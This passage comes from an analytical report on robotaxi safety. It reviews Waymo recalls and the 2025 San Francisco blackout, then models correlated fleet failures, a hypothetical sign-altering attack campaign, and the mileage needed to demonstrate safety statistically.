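Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026 is closer to a perception failure. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. The company's safety committee began reviewing these events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until it had put operational safeguards in place.

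On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. Waymo says the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or may have failed to recognise the construction zone. The filing does not show whether the seven cars entered the same zone. If they did, the case resembles the towed pickup, in that one arrangement of objects misled each car that reached it.

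Waymo updated the software between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June. In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, three cars had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions. Waymo then filed another recall over closed lanes. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events, but said it was still working on a remedy. It is unclear from these accounts whether the autumn entries had the same cause as those in spring.

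An incident involving one car led to Waymo's recall over flooding. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, and it slowed down but did not stop. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles across two hardware generations, so the newer hardware did not remove the fault. Both generations may use the same driving rule.

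Waymo responded to the flood within a day by barring its cars from certain places and weather conditions, using operational controls and map changes. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall on 6 May. The restrictions worked without a new network or a full explanation of the error because the company could identify in advance where floods were likely.

### A blackout and a shared help desk

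During the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, most robotaxis handled the dark traffic signals correctly, but the remote assistance they all relied on failed.

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, according to the utility (Smart Cities Dive). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It adds that the company set up the confirmation checks during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

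In an ordinary week, dark signals are few and scattered, so cars' requests for remote help arrive at different times and a modest team can answer them. The blackout darkened hundreds of signals at once, so many requests came together. Even a small excess of requests can cause long delays. If the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles.

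Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96 per cent of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Not all the stops involved dark signals. Some cars stopped more than once, and the figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in some news reports is the number of stops.

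City officials dispute how early the trouble began. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, told a hearing that problems with the cars started almost immediately. Her staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

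Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The distinction matters for safety targets because a count of crashes per mile would leave out harm such as a delayed ambulance. At the hearing in March, Waymo cited an 88 per cent reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers in the city. That figure could be accurate and still leave out most of what went wrong that evening.

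### From first event to repair

The table counts days from the first known event. Each vehicle total is the number in the recall, except for the blackout, where it is the number of cars that entered the area.

| Case | What the cars shared | Vehicles | First restriction or update | Last vehicle updated | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup, 2023 | Same object and same logic | 444 | Day 9 | Day 32 | Two minor collisions |
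| School buses, 2025 | Same logic in many places | 3,067 | Day 44 | Day 56 | 12 citations, no collisions |
| Blackout, 2025 | Remote assistance | 829 | Service suspended about 55 minutes after requests surged | Not a recall | Ambulance and fire crews delayed |
| Flooded road, 2026 | Same logic in many places | 3,791 | Same day | Permanent fix pending in May | One empty car entered floodwater |
| Construction zones, 2026 | Same logic, possibly the same sites | 3,871 | After review began on day 9 | Day 79 | No collisions listed |

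Restrictions can take effect far sooner than software repairs, but only once the company knows there is a problem. The repair time, including the time the company takes to notice that separate errors have one cause, determines how many vehicles an attack can reach. The next section gives a formula for this number.

That delay could be long for an altered sign. Some cases of robotaxis passing school buses came to light because the buses carry cameras that record vehicles ignoring the stop arm, and because police and journalists took an interest. Few stop signs have a camera pointed at them. If a car fails to detect a sign but crosses the junction safely, it may record nothing unusual. A company could still find the pattern by comparing each car's detections with its stored map, or by noticing that several cars erred at one spot.

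### When stopping is the common failure

An automated vehicle that is uncertain how to proceed generally stops and requests help. This is sensible for one car on a quiet street, but if hundreds do it in the same district, they block the road and each other. Some robotaxis in the blackout were blocking other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require releasing particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

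A company that halts its service still has to park or retrieve its cars. Waymo had begun recalling cars to its depots at about 3 pm because its facilities had lost power. It let trips in progress continue at first, because its protocol was to take riders to their destinations. After suspending service, it told the cars to pull over, then brought them back in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

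Crowds can cause a similar problem without a power cut. Clark (2026) reports in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* that about a dozen Waymo cars were stuck for so long after the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 that some ran out of battery. Waymo's roadside crews cleared some of them, and tow trucks removed others.

Regulators can also stop a whole fleet over the behaviour of a few vehicles, because the fleet has one permit and one operator. They could not sensibly withdraw every human driver's licence because of one crash. After California's freeway ban in November 2026, Waymo suspended freeway trips across the country, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. In 2023 regulators revoked the permit of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise eventually ceased operations, according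 to the Cyprus Mail.

A fleet-wide stop may be the right decision, since continuing to drive with a dangerous fault could be much worse. But the disruption grows with the fleet's share of a city's transport, and an attacker might try to cause a stop deliberately. A perception attack that only made cars hesitate could overwhelm the remote assistants with requests, and a single proven attack might lead a cautious company to withdraw every car. Restricting cars only in the affected area, as in the flood case, would be much less disruptive. Local restrictions suit an altered sign at a known junction better than a patch on a moving lorry.

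Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a blacked-out region so that cars send fewer requests. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, want robotaxi companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, a form of staged growth discussed later. Cummings also wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

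### Deliberate attacks

None of the accounts above attributes a fault to an attacker. The research covered recall filings, official inquiries and news reports on accidental faults, but did not include a search for publicly confirmed, deliberate perception attacks on fleets in service. The lack of an example is therefore no evidence that no such attack has happened.

People also attack robotaxis physically. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco vandalised a Waymo car and set it on fire with a firework, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The attack did not exploit software that the cars share, so the crowd would have had to find and burn each further car separately.

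Even a complete record of accidental faults would not show how often attacks would happen. The chance that a robotaxi meets a badly towed pickup depends on the habits of tow-truck drivers, which probably change little from year to year. But attacks depend on how many people want to cause harm, know of a weakness and expect to escape punishment, and that number could rise sharply after one widely shared video.

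These accidental faults are better evidence of what happens once a trigger exists, such as how many cars repeat an error and how long the company takes to respond. They may still understate the harm from an attack, because an attacker could choose the time and place that would do the most damage and try to keep the fault from being noticed.

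## Per-mile arithmetic when failures are correlated

Correlation does not change the number of deaths to expect from a fleet. A hypothetical fleet of 100,000 automated cars, each driving 12,000 miles a year, covers 1.2 billion miles a year. At an average of one death per 100 million miles, the expected toll is 12 deaths a year. This is true whether each death comes from a separate error or one flaw causes many of them, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when its parts are related. The hypothetical rate is close to NHTSA's estimate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2025.

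Positive risk balance compares expected harm, so it also still works when failures are correlated, provided that the expected total includes every cause of death, even attacks that nobody has carried out yet. Two fleets with the same true average will kill about the same number of people over a long enough period, however much the deaths cluster. But the independence assumption matters when estimating how bad a single year can be, because that depends on the clustering.

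### How far a year can stray from the average

Statisticians measure spread with the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the data. Suppose that each of N cars has a probability p of causing a death in a given year, that no car causes more than one, and that r is the correlation between any two cars. If r is 0, the cars fail independently, and if r is 1, they always fail together. For the number of deaths in the fleet:

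variance = Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)r]

The part before the bracket is the variance for independent cars, and the bracket accounts for correlation between pairs. Each car adds its own variance, and each ordered pair of cars adds a covariance, which measures how much the two cars' failures go together. A fleet of 100,000 has about ten billion ordered pairs, so even a very weak correlation between each pair can add more variance than the cars do individually. Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori (2008) give an equivalent formula in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*. Toxicologists have used similar models for counts of affected fetuses in a litter, engineers for storage systems, and analysts for the number of loans that will default together.

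In the example, p is 0.00012. If the cars are independent, the bracket equals 1, the variance is 12 and the standard deviation is about 3.5 deaths. If r is 0.001, one car causing a death raises the probability that another given car also does so in the same year from about 1 in 8,300 to about 1 in 900. The expected toll is still 12 deaths, but the variance is about 101 times larger, so the standard deviation is ten times larger, at about 35 deaths.

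When r is 0.001, the death rate per car in a fleet of any size varies from year to year at least as much as it would in a fleet of 1,000 independent cars (1 divided by r). The fleet of 100,000 is already equivalent to about 990 independent cars, so adding a million more would barely reduce the variation.

### Ordinary deaths plus a rare campaign

Unlike a correlation coefficient, the common-shock model identifies what links the cars' failures. It divides harm into ordinary failures, which are independent from car to car, and rare events that raise the failure probability of many cars at once. For perception attacks, the rare event is a campaign, meaning one attacker's use of one attack in one or more places until someone stops it.

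Fleet A is the fleet whose failures are independent. Fleet B has the same number of cars and drives the same distance. Its ordinary errors cause an average of 11 deaths a year, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance of an attack campaign that kills 100 people. The campaign adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 death to the yearly average, bringing it to 12, so both fleets have the same per-mile rate.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
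|---|---|---|
| Expected ordinary deaths per year | 12 | 11 |
| Expected campaign deaths per year | 0 | 1 |
| Expected total | 12 | 12 |
| Standard deviation | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Average toll in the worst 1 per cent of years | 22 | 111 |
| Chance of 50 or more deaths in a year | about 2 in 10¹⁶ | about 1 per cent |

Fleet A will practically never have a year with 50 deaths, while Fleet B has about a 10 per cent chance of one in any decade. In 99 years out of 100, Fleet B averages 11 deaths and appears about 8 per cent safer than Fleet A. The correlation between two of its cars is only about 0.00008, and nobody could detect it by comparing cars in ordinary years because it comes entirely from an event that has probably not happened yet.

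Safety engineers already have a model that can represent both fleets. In a compound Poisson process, events arrive at random times with some average frequency, and each causes a random amount of harm. Hegna (2019), in *Software Safety Demonstration and Indemnification*, a memoir by a retired reliability engineer, describes versions of this process as the basis of safety and reliability theory. If λ events occur per year on average and each kills D people, then:

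expected deaths per year = λ × average of D

variance = λ × average of D²

Squaring D gives large events much more weight. Fleet B's ordinary crashes contribute 11 × 1² = 11 to the variance, and its campaigns contribute 0.01 × 100² = 100. Campaigns therefore account for a twelfth of the expected deaths and about nine-tenths of the variance. (The total of 111 differs slightly from the table's figure, which rounds from the square root of 110, because a Poisson process allows two campaigns in one year.)

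A per-mile rate combines frequency and severity into one number. This loses little information in ordinary traffic, where nearly all fatal crashes are of similar severity. *Quick Facts 2024*, a federal summary of road statistics, counts 39,254 deaths in 36,297 fatal crashes, or 1.08 deaths per crash. The rate loses more information when one event can kill a hundred people.

Two fleets with the same mean and variance can have different risks of a very bad year. Hisakado and colleagues analyse several kinds of correlated failure. In the beta-binomial model, the failure probability varies smoothly, whereas in a mixture of two binomials it takes one of two values, as it does in Fleet B. A beta-binomial fleet with the same mean and variance as Fleet B would have a similar chance of 50 or more deaths in a year, about 0.8 per cent. But its chance of 100 or more would be roughly 1 in 30,000, compared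 with 1 in 100 for Fleet B. Estimating the risk of the worst years therefore requires knowing what the shared cause is and how many people it could kill.

Human drivers' accidents are not fully independent either. Kim, Kleiber and Weber (2022), in *Microscopic Traffic Models, Accidents, and Insurance Losses*, model road accidents as independent only for a given mix of traffic conditions. That mix changes from year to year with weather and travel demand, so accident risk is higher for everyone in some years.

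National figures also point to shared causes. American road deaths fell by about 2,600 between 2024 and 2025. If deaths were independent and the underlying risk had not changed, the standard deviation of the difference between two years would be only about 275, so something must have changed for many drivers at once. But deaths fell by only 6.7 per cent, while a campaign year in Fleet B has about ten times as many deaths as an ordinary one.

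### Why a larger fleet does not dilute a shared cause

Insurers can cover house fires cheaply because a company with a million policies can predict its yearly losses much more accurately, relative to their size, than one with a thousand. Similarly, when vehicle failures are independent, yearly deaths become more predictable relative to their average as the fleet grows. If Fleet A grew to a million cars, it would average 120 deaths a year, and the worst 1 per cent of years would average about 150, or 25 per cent above the mean, compared with 85 per cent for the original fleet of 100,000.

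A shared cause does not average out like this. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a version of this result for AI agents that run on the same underlying model. Each agent's harm is the sum of its own random part and its share of a common shock. As the number of agents grows, the random parts average out but the common part stays the same per agent, so the average harm in the worst years approaches a floor above the long-run mean.

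For Fleet B, where a campaign has a 1 per cent chance of occurring and kills one person per thousand cars, their formula gives an average of 1.11 deaths per thousand cars in the worst 1 per cent of years, about nine times the long-run mean of 0.12. That ratio is the same for a hundred thousand cars and ten million. The paper is preliminary and about finance, but its proof uses only the structure of the shock, so it applies equally well to vehicles.

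The theorem requires each car's share of the shock to stay constant as the fleet grows, which is not always true of physical attacks. If a company adds cars in the cities it already serves, more of them pass each altered sign, and a campaign's death toll grows with the fleet. If it expands into new cities instead, a campaign at the same hundred signs kills no more people than before. The table shows the effect of growing the fleet tenfold while the chance of a campaign stays at 1 per cent a year.

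| | Mean and standard deviation, 100,000 cars | Mean and standard deviation, 1,000,000 cars | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet A, no campaigns | 12 and 3.5 | 120 and 11 | falls from 29% to 9% |
| Fleet B, more cars in the same cities | 12 and 10.5 | 120 and 100 | falls from 87% to 83% |
| Fleet B, same density in new cities | 12 and 10.5 | 111 and 14.5 | falls from 87% to 13% |

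The last row is optimistic, because a fleet in ten times as many cities gives potential attackers more opportunities. If each group of 100,000 cars had a separate 1 per cent chance of a campaign, the standard deviation would be about 28 per cent of the mean. Some diversification would remain unless one campaign inspired another, in which case the fleet would again behave more like the middle row.

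*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) estimates the expected cost of shared failures among insured AI agents as the chance of a shock, times the number of agents, times the loss per agent. The smallest of its three scenarios has a 1 per cent chance of a shock and a loss of $50,000 per agent. This adds $50 million to the expected cost, which implies 100,000 agents. An insurer would usually pay nothing for shared failures, but in one year out of a hundred it would owe $5 billion. Even if it charged every customer the correct average premium, it would not have collected enough to cover that loss if the bad year came early.

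### The toll of one campaign

The figure of 100 deaths per campaign is the loss given a campaign, meaning the harm to expect if a campaign does take place, leaving aside how likely it is. For an attack on fixed places such as road signs, we can estimate it as:

loss given a campaign = sites × fleet passes per site per day × days × chance of misperception × chance that a misperception kills

In the Fleet B example, an attacker alters 100 signs, and 200 of the fleet's cars pass each sign every day for ten days. Half of these 200,000 passes lead to a misperception, and one misperception in a thousand kills someone, so the attack causes 100 × 200 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 100 deaths. The 200 passes a day imply a dense fleet, since at a junction with 10,000 vehicles a day, one vehicle in fifty would have to belong to it.

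The toll is the product of the factors, so doubling any one of them doubles the toll. The table changes one factor at a time and leaves the others at their original values.

| Factor | Original value | Lower value | Deaths | Higher value | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 100 | 10 | 10 | 300 | 300 |
| Passes per site per day | 200 | 32 | 16 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Days | 10 | 1 | 10 | 56 | 560 |
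| Chance of misperception | 0.5 | 0.067 | 13 | 1 | 200 |
| Chance that a misperception kills | 0.001 | 0.00006 | 6 | 0.006 | 600 |

The lower figure for passes corresponds to a fleet of 3,871 cars, the size of Waymo's in July 2026, if each car drove 50,000 miles a year and the fleet used roads in the same proportions as Fleet B. The higher figure corresponds to a fleet of a million cars in the same cities. The same campaign would therefore be about sixty times deadlier against the larger fleet, with no extra work by the attacker.

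The durations are Waymo's response times in the flood and school-bus cases.

The chance of misperception ranges from the average in Wang and colleagues' test of production cars to the rate at which the successful designs hid a stop sign from one of those cars. An attacker who finds nothing that works probably won't start a campaign, so that possibility belongs in the 1 per cent yearly chance of a campaign, not in the loss. A campaign that does take place is therefore more likely to have a high success rate.

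There seems to be no published figure for the chance that a misperception kills someone. As a rough guide, there were about 0.6 deaths per 100 police-recorded crashes in the 2024 road statistics. At that rate, a value of 0.001 means that about one misperception in six leads to a crash of average severity. This seems high for a missed stop sign, since the car may still detect cross traffic and brake, and the junction may be empty. If only one misperception in a hundred leads to a crash, the campaign kills about six people. But an attack that hides a stationary lorry on a fast road could well be worse than the example.

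Experience so far is too limited to settle the matter. The 12 school-bus citations involved no known collision, but they are compatible with a true collision rate as high as 22 per cent.

Multiplying all the higher values in the table gives about 200,000 deaths, which is unrealistic because the factors depend on one another. A deadlier attack tends to be stopped sooner. In a fleet that normally has one death a month, a campaign that kills ten people a day, as in the example, would be obvious. The company would probably suspend service within a day or two, even before it knew the cause, and the toll would be nearer 20 than 100.

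A less deadly attack might last longer. Suppose a misperception has a 0.00002 chance of being fatal instead of 0.001. The campaign would then cause one death every five days, about six times the fleet's normal rate, and the company might take weeks to connect the crashes. Over 56 days it would kill about 11 people. The 100-death example is therefore towards the severe end for a fleet of this size, unless the company is slow to respond or the attacker can reach far more places at once.

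This also limits how much of Nagaraj and Lee's argument applies to cars. They prove that detecting a failure cannot reduce the risk from an irreversible action, because detection comes too late. This is true of each death, but a physical campaign consists of many passes over several days, and stopping it on the first day prevents most of the deaths.

Their result fits a malicious software update better. Such an update is not a perception attack, since the attacker has to break into the company's systems, but it is a useful comparison because it doesn't depend on physical sites. If a malicious update caused every car to make one dangerous misperception per mile, Fleet B would make about 3.3 million in a day, compared with 10,000 a day in the sign campaign. At one death per thousand misperceptions, that would be about 3,300 deaths in a day. The failures could begin everywhere in the same minute.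 Physical attacks are much more limited, because someone has to alter each site and cars have to drive past before anyone removes the alteration.

### When an attacker chooses the place and time

So far the example has treated a campaign as a random event, but an attacker can choose where and when to act. A per-mile rate is useful for prediction because it describes a vehicle on a certain kind of road. If the same vehicles drive twice as many similar miles, they should have about twice as many ordinary crashes. The risk from a deliberate attack doesn't scale with miles in this way because it also depends on what the attacker wants.

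Ordinary safety models rely heavily on failures rarely coinciding. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) simulates a vehicle whose perception and driving policy, the part that decides what to do, can both fail. In the model, the driving policy is assumed to be at least as likely to fail when perception has failed as when it has worked. This assumption makes little difference to the result, because the two parts seldom fail on the same hazard by chance. Most accidents in the model happen when the driving policy fails after the vehicle has detected the hazard correctly.

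An attack on a chosen junction can reverse that result. Suppose perception normally fails on one approach in 10,000, and one such failure in 100 leads to a crash. When perception works, the car crashes on one approach in 100,000. Perception failures then cause only about a tenth of crashes. If an attacker changes only the sign, and the attack works half the time, the crash risk rises to about one in 200 per approach. That is more than 400 times the normal level, and nearly all of it comes from perception failures.

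An attacker's choices also affect the other factors in the loss formula. If an average junction sees 20 of the fleet's cars a day and the busiest see 200, a campaign at the busiest hundred would kill ten times as many people as one at a hundred junctions picked at random. Timing matters too, since the false stop sign in Ma and colleagues' outdoor test worked much better in sunshine than at night. An average over all miles and hours suits accidents, which are spread across them, but it can be far too low for a campaign.

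A larger fleet may also attract more attacks. Nagaraj and Lee treat this as a difference between accidents and attacks, and describe agents that share a model as an attractive target. In their analysis, the unavoidable shared risk rises with fleet size if the attacker's reward grows with the fleet and the cost of the attack does not.

The same could be true of cars. Suppose Fleet B grows tenfold in the same cities, so that a campaign would kill 1,000 people, and the greater publicity doubles the yearly chance of a campaign from 1 to 2 per cent. Expected deaths are then 110 + 20 = 130 on 12 billion miles, or 1.08 per 100 million instead of 1.00. The rate has risen by 8 per cent, although the cars, the roads and the quality of the software have not changed. A rate measured on a small fleet might therefore be too low for a large one, even if the measurement was perfect.

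Insurers face a similar difficulty with AI providers. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains that insurers can deal with hurricanes and pandemics partly because the trigger comes from outside and the severity follows something measurable, such as wind speed. Unlike a hurricane, an attacker can seek out the most vulnerable target. Past storms help insurers estimate how often future ones will occur, but a decade without attacks on a robotaxi fleet is a poor guide to the risk in the next year.

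The 1 per cent chance in the example therefore has no firm basis. If it were 0.1 per cent, Fleet B would expect 11.1 deaths a year and would be safer than Fleet A. If it were 10 per cent, Fleet B would expect 21 deaths, or 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the American average. Fleet B would match the 2025 American rate of 1.10 if the chance were about 2.2 per cent a year. Whether Fleet B is safer than human drivers thus depends on a judgement about attackers that cannot be drawn from crash records. The estimate of the loss given a campaign is also uncertain, but a company can improve it with tests.

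### Which objections to per-mile targets this supports

Correlation does not make a per-mile rate wrong. Expected deaths can be calculated for a fleet that shares software, and a fleet with correlated failures can be safer than human drivers. If it is much safer in ordinary traffic, it could suffer an occasional campaign and still save many lives. Suppose Fleet B's ordinary errors caused 5 deaths a year instead of 11. With a 5 per cent yearly chance of a campaign that killed 100 people, it would average 10 deaths a year, compared with the 13 expected from human drivers over the same distance at the 2025 rate.

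The arithmetic supports the complaint that a per-mile target leaves out the risk of a catastrophic year. Fleet A and Fleet B would both meet a limit of one death per 100 million miles. A regulator who considered a year with 50 deaths unacceptable would need a second number, such as the chance of exceeding that toll or the number of deaths if an attack campaign occurs. The fleet-wide risk limits discussed later are built from numbers of this kind.

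Reasonable people can disagree about whether a regulator should care that deaths are concentrated in one campaign. A hundred deaths in one campaign are no worse for the victims than a hundred deaths in separate crashes. If Fleet B's deaths from ordinary crashes fell to 10 a year, it would average 11 deaths a year in total, and a regulator who still preferred Fleet A would be accepting one extra expected death a year to avoid a rare disaster. That might be hard to justify to the families of people killed in ordinary crashes.

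Concentrated harm still matters for practical reasons. A hundred deaths in ten days, with many more people injured, could overwhelm one city's hospitals, while the same casualties spread over several years and a whole country would not. A company might have to withdraw every car, which would strand passengers and could push some of them back into more dangerous forms of transport. Concentrated harm may also be harder to insure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* cites Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, who argued that insurers may be able to absorb one large loss from a single customer but cannot easily price correlated losses from a failure at a shared AI provider. Deaths per mile leaves out these additional harms, so even someone who cares only about expected harm should count them.

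A per-mile target permits more deaths as the fleet grows, and that objection applies equally when cars fail independently. Correlation also keeps the yearly death toll from becoming much more predictable as the fleet grows, unless the fleet expands into places that one attack campaign cannot reach.

The objection that correlation undermines the evidence for a low rate is much stronger. If a company estimates its rate from crashes on the road and treats those crashes as independent when calculating the margin of error, Fleet B's figures will look reassuring in 99 years out of 100, and the margin will be about a third of what it should be. The next section covers how many miles without a death would be enough to rule out a shared weakness. Redundant sensors might reduce r, but that also needs separate evidence.

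Deliberate attacks raise the most serious difficulty. One can include them in a per-mile rate by multiplying the chance of a campaign by its toll and dividing by the miles driven, as the example does. But the rate is then partly a forecast of human behaviour, and it can change overnight even if the vehicles do not. A regulator could ask the company to state that forecast separately, so that a low figure for ordinary crashes does not hide an optimistic guess about attackers.

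## What accident-free miles can prove

A fleet that has driven many miles without killing anyone may have been lucky. The more miles it drives without a death, the less plausible a high true death rate becomes. Statisticians can quantify this, but the usual calculation assumes that failures are independent.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability of a death in any one mile. A mile then passes without a death with probability 1 − p. If the miles are independent, the probability that n miles all pass without a death is:

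(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

By convention, analysts reject a value of p if a fleet with that death rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, they can reject it once pn reaches 3:

miles needed = 3 ÷ p

The fleet therefore has to drive far enough that, at the rate in question, it would have caused three deaths on average.

The best-known use of this formula is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Their benchmark was the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 (more exactly 2.996) by 0.0000000109 gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

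That is the minimum, because any death raises the requirement. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent would require a fleet to record 96 deaths over about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the formula used for the minimum requires only about 4 million miles without an injury.

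The 95 per cent confidence in this method means that a fleet whose rate was above the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. The probability that a passing fleet's rate is below the limit may differ from 95 per cent, because it also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

### Waymo's record against the bound

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. They were adding about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (October 2026). If nobody had died in a crash involving these cars over the 271.3 million miles, the formula would give an upper limit of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the same as the American rate for 2025.

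But at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of the car, fell into the road and was struck by another car, according to an Arizona news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the national rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison includes this one. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74. The upper limit rises to 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, and a fleet would need 435 million miles to show a rate below 1.09. At its current pace, Waymo would reach that in spring 2027 if nobody else died.

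The national rate is also a doubtful benchmark for a robotaxi. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). An empty car can kill a pedestrian but has no occupants who could die, so its death rate per mile should be lower even if it drives no better than a person.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile over an earlier 50 million miles. Waymo's figures also imply about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where human drivers would have had about 58. Deaths probably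 fall along with serious injuries in ordinary traffic, but they need not do so for a fault that is rare and usually fatal, such as failing to detect a stationary lorry at high speed.

### What correlation does to the count

The derivation raises 1 − p to the power n, which assumes that every mile is an independent trial. The two Waymo cars that hit the same towed pickup in Phoenix show why that assumption can fail.

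Survey researchers have a similar problem. If a pollster interviews ten people from each household, members of a household tend to agree, so a thousand interviews contain less information than a thousand interviews with strangers. The correction is the design effect, which resembles the bracket in the variance formula for correlated cars. If each cluster contains m exposures, and r is the correlation between any two of them:

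effective miles = miles driven ÷ [1 + (m − 1)r]

An exposure is one mile, and a cluster might be all the miles a fleet drives through one district on one day. With 1,000 miles per cluster and a correlation of 0.01 between miles in the same cluster, the divisor is 10.99, so 275 million miles count as about 25 million independent miles.

| Miles per cluster | Correlation | 275 million miles count as | Upper limit on deaths per 100 million miles |
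|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 275 million | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 138 million | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 25 million | 12 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2.7 million | 110 |

A correlation of 0.01 is large for rare events. After one death in a cluster, each of the other 999 miles has about a 1 per cent chance of another, so deaths come in groups of about eleven. If every group had exactly eleven deaths, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 76 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, instead of 5 per cent. Bringing that chance back down to 5 per cent would require about 3 billion miles, which would take Waymo 15 years at 50 million a quarter.

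The design effect is an approximation, and it can be misleading when only some failures are independent. Fleet B, which combines independent errors with a rare campaign, has a design effect of about 9 by the variance formula. If it drove 275 million miles without a death, that would be nearly as strong evidence about its independent errors as it would be for a fully independent fleet, but almost no evidence about campaigns. Applying the same discount to both hides this difference.

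### Starting from partial beliefs

The zero-failure bound does not use what engineers knew before driving began. Bayesian methods include this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible death rates, then update it with the results of driving. But with so few deaths, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete distribution over rates near one death per 100 million miles.

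Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to automated vehicles using two beliefs. The assessor states how confident they are that the vehicle has met an engineering goal, such as a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. They also state the lowest rate they believe any vehicle could achieve. Many priors fit these two beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test.

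Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the vehicle meets the goal, and the vehicle then drives without a death. The worst prior puts 90 per cent of the probability exactly on the goal and the other 10 per cent just above the limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 10 per cent goes there because a vehicle just over the limit is hard to tell from a safe one, whereas test driving would soon expose a much worse vehicle.

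The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the vehicle is the safe one. The chance of driving 69 million miles without a death is 47 per cent for a vehicle at the limit and 99 per cent for the safe one, so doing so raises the odds to 19 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent. The assessor needs only a quarter of RAND's mileage. An assessor who started only 10 per cent confident that the vehicle was safe would need 476 million miles.

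With one death in the record, the same method requires far more miles, about 1.6 billion for an assessor who was 90 per cent confident. The requirement is this high because Zhao and colleagues set the floor at one death in 10¹⁵ miles, about 300 years of all American driving. The worst prior assumes that a safe vehicle would be at this floor, where even one death would be almost impossible. If the floor were one death in 10 billion miles, the requirement would be about 500 million miles. The higher floor seems more realistic when the rate counts every death regardless of fault, since even a perfect robotaxi cannot stop a motorcyclist from hitting it from behind.

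### When one failure changes the chance of the next

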